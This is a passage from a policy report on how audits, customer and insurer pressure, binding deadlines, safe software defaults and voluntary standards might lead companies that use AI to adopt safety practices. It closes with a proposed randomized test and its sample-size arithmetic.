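One possible reason is that in the 1990s the codes required companies to work continually on reducing waste but did not specify by how much. An auditor checking such a requirement can confirm that a company has a plan, a budget and a responsible manager, even if its emissions stay the same.

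AI audits could have the same weakness. The ISO standard for AI management covers how an organization manages its AI systems, so a company could be certified while its hiring program wrongly rejects qualified women. Testing the program's results, as New York City's hiring law requires, is a more direct check. Even then, the company may have no duty to fix what the auditor finds, so the gap can remain after the audit has corrected the gap error.

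### Pressure from customers and insurers

A large customer can make a voluntary standard compulsory for its suppliers. Suppliers then have a reason to comply even if their managers underestimate the risk, because the managers know they would otherwise lose the contract.

Cyber Essentials, a British cybersecurity certificate, gives some evidence that companies adopt safety practices when their customers require them. The share of large British businesses that required the certificate from suppliers rose from 10% to 26% in a year, while the share of small businesses that held it rose from 5% to 12%. One small technology business told interviewers it was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it". However, several well-publicized cyber attacks also worried managers during that time, and the figures for large businesses come from only 155 interviews. Among businesses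 of all sizes, just 3% required the certificate.

European customers are starting to make similar demands about AI. Okoro and Radeljić list the forms these demands can take, including questionnaires, warranties, audit clauses and duties to report incidents. A supplier may have to provide evidence of its data quality, testing and human oversight. Their study is a legal analysis, so it can't show whether such clauses change what suppliers do. Questionnaires on their own may achieve little, since before 2000 small American firms answered most of their customers' Y2K questionnaires inaccurately or not at all.

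Contracts also work poorly when the buyer has less bargaining power, as a small company usually does when it buys from a large AI developer. Even buyers with a choice don't always insist on safeguards. One medium-sized business in the British survey bought a new customer-management program after pointing out that it didn't support multi-factor authentication, a basic protection against stolen passwords.

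Insurers can correct a consequence error by putting a price on the risk. One charity told the British interviewers that insurance without Cyber Essentials would be "prohibitively expensive". But only 10% of businesses had a dedicated cyber policy, and another 37% had some cover within a wider one. A further 22% did not know whether they were insured, even though the interviewers spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security, so the price of cover can't influence those businesses.

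Insurance can also discourage safety if the premium doesn't depend on the company's safety practices. Suppose a practice costs £1,000 a year and reduces a company's expected annual losses by £1,500. An uninsured company would gain £500 a year by adopting it, but a fully insured company whose premium stayed the same would lose £1,000, because the £1,500 reduction in losses would go to the insurer. Insurers would need to know which AI practices reduce claims before they could set the right discount, and they have had much less time to learn this about AI than about fire or theft.

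### Binding deadlines

A binding deadline is an alternative to voluntary adoption, and it can make an existing list of good practices mandatory. In November 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog by set dates. At first, agencies normally had two weeks to fix recent flaws. Private companies can consult the same catalog, but the order does not bind them.

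Comparing federal agencies with private companies could be a good test of whether deadlines speed up patching. Both learn of the flaws in the catalog on the same day, but only the agencies face a deadline to fix them. If the agencies patched these flaws faster than the companies did, but were no faster with flaws outside the catalog, the deadline would be the likely reason, since better-funded IT departments would probably patch both kinds faster.

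NIS2 registrations in Germany jumped just before the legal deadline but hardly changed around the later, informal one. This is some evidence that deadlines prompt organizations to act when they know a rule covers them and have been putting off the work. Deadlines don't correct an organization's mistaken belief that a rule doesn't apply to it.

A rule can also influence companies before it takes effect. Vidovic and Khanna describe how regulators in Japan and Europe can use the threat of stricter rules to encourage companies to join voluntary programs. In their review of research on responsible AI, Deng and colleagues advise policymakers to use expected regulation as a signal, since it can prompt companies to build expertise. The EU probably weakened that signal when it postponed its high-risk AI rules to December 2027.

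### Building safety into the product

AI developers and vendors can bypass most of these steps by making a safe setting the default. For example, a hiring program could keep records of its decisions unless the customer turns record-keeping off. If all 1,000 companies in the invented example used such a program and 10% turned it off, 900 would still keep records, compared with the 180 that acted after awareness was combined with an outside check.

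Other kinds of software show how much the supplier's choices matter. Updates that install silently reach vulnerable machines sooner than manual ones, and some suppliers' cookie banners are far more likely than others' to have a reject button. Part of the difference between banner suppliers may be due to the kinds of customers who chose them.

A stronger version makes the customer act before continuing. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán et al., 2019) studied networks that quarantine a vulnerable machine until its owner fixes it. It described quarantine as potentially more effective than notices, which had produced disappointing results. An AI vendor could similarly block a customer from using a general-purpose tool for hiring until the customer names someone to oversee that use. Some customers would lie or switch to a less demanding product.

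Defaults suit practices that software can carry out, such as keeping records, labelling AI-generated images or asking for approval before an AI agent makes a payment. They can't give a recruiter the time to examine a doubtful ranking. They may also lead customers to assume that the vendor has taken care of everything, as many firms wrongly assumed about their cloud providers under the GDPR.

Developers' public commitments mostly concern their own organizations. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promised to assess the severe risks of their most advanced models and to publish how they would manage those risks. The commitments require nothing of the businesses that use the models, but those businesses could still benefit if developers published enough for customers to check their safety claims.

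### What voluntary adoption does well

Voluntary standards can adapt faster than laws. Australia replaced its ten AI guardrails with six practices after 13 months, while the EU had to pass an amending law to change the AI Act's dates. A voluntary standard also lets a bank and a two-person design studio adopt different practices, without lawmakers having to foresee both cases.

Starting early lets a company learn before the rules are final. Some early work is useful whatever the final rules require. For example, every company needs to know which AI tools its staff use, and it can usually find out cheaply. Detailed paperwork for a particular law is riskier, because the company may have to redo it when the official standards appear.

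Safety practices may also benefit companies commercially. The Australian government says they bring higher productivity, more trust from customers, lower risk and more innovation. It makes these claims alongside the Responsible AI Index, which relies on companies' own reports. Well-run companies may simply be more productive and also have more safety practices. Research on chemical accidents provides a firmer figure. By Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's lower estimate, Responsible Care prevented $180 million in losses a year.

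The commercial argument for voluntary safety practices is weakest when people outside the company bear the harm and can't tell where it came from. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program usually doesn't know why, and the employer may never notice that it lost a good candidate. The employer would then get little warning from customers, insurers or its own accounts, so the case for a binding rule is stronger.

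### Testing the remedies on companies that use AI

None of the experiments described here tested whether a remedy leads companies to adopt AI safety practices. Such evidence may be scarce elsewhere too, since Deng and colleagues found hardly any controlled experiments in their review.

An AI vendor could test what leads companies to adopt safety practices by randomly assigning its business customers to receive a notice, a free outside check, a safer default setting or nothing. Some months later, it could look at the settings in its own product to see which safeguards each group used. This would avoid the problem of companies overstating their safety practices in surveys, but it would miss any practices the software doesn't record.

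The test would not have to be very large. In the invented example, full awareness raises the share of companies that act from 4% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a vendor would need about 550 companies in each group, or 2,200 for all four. If a notice raised the share only from 4% to 5%, each group would need about 6,700.
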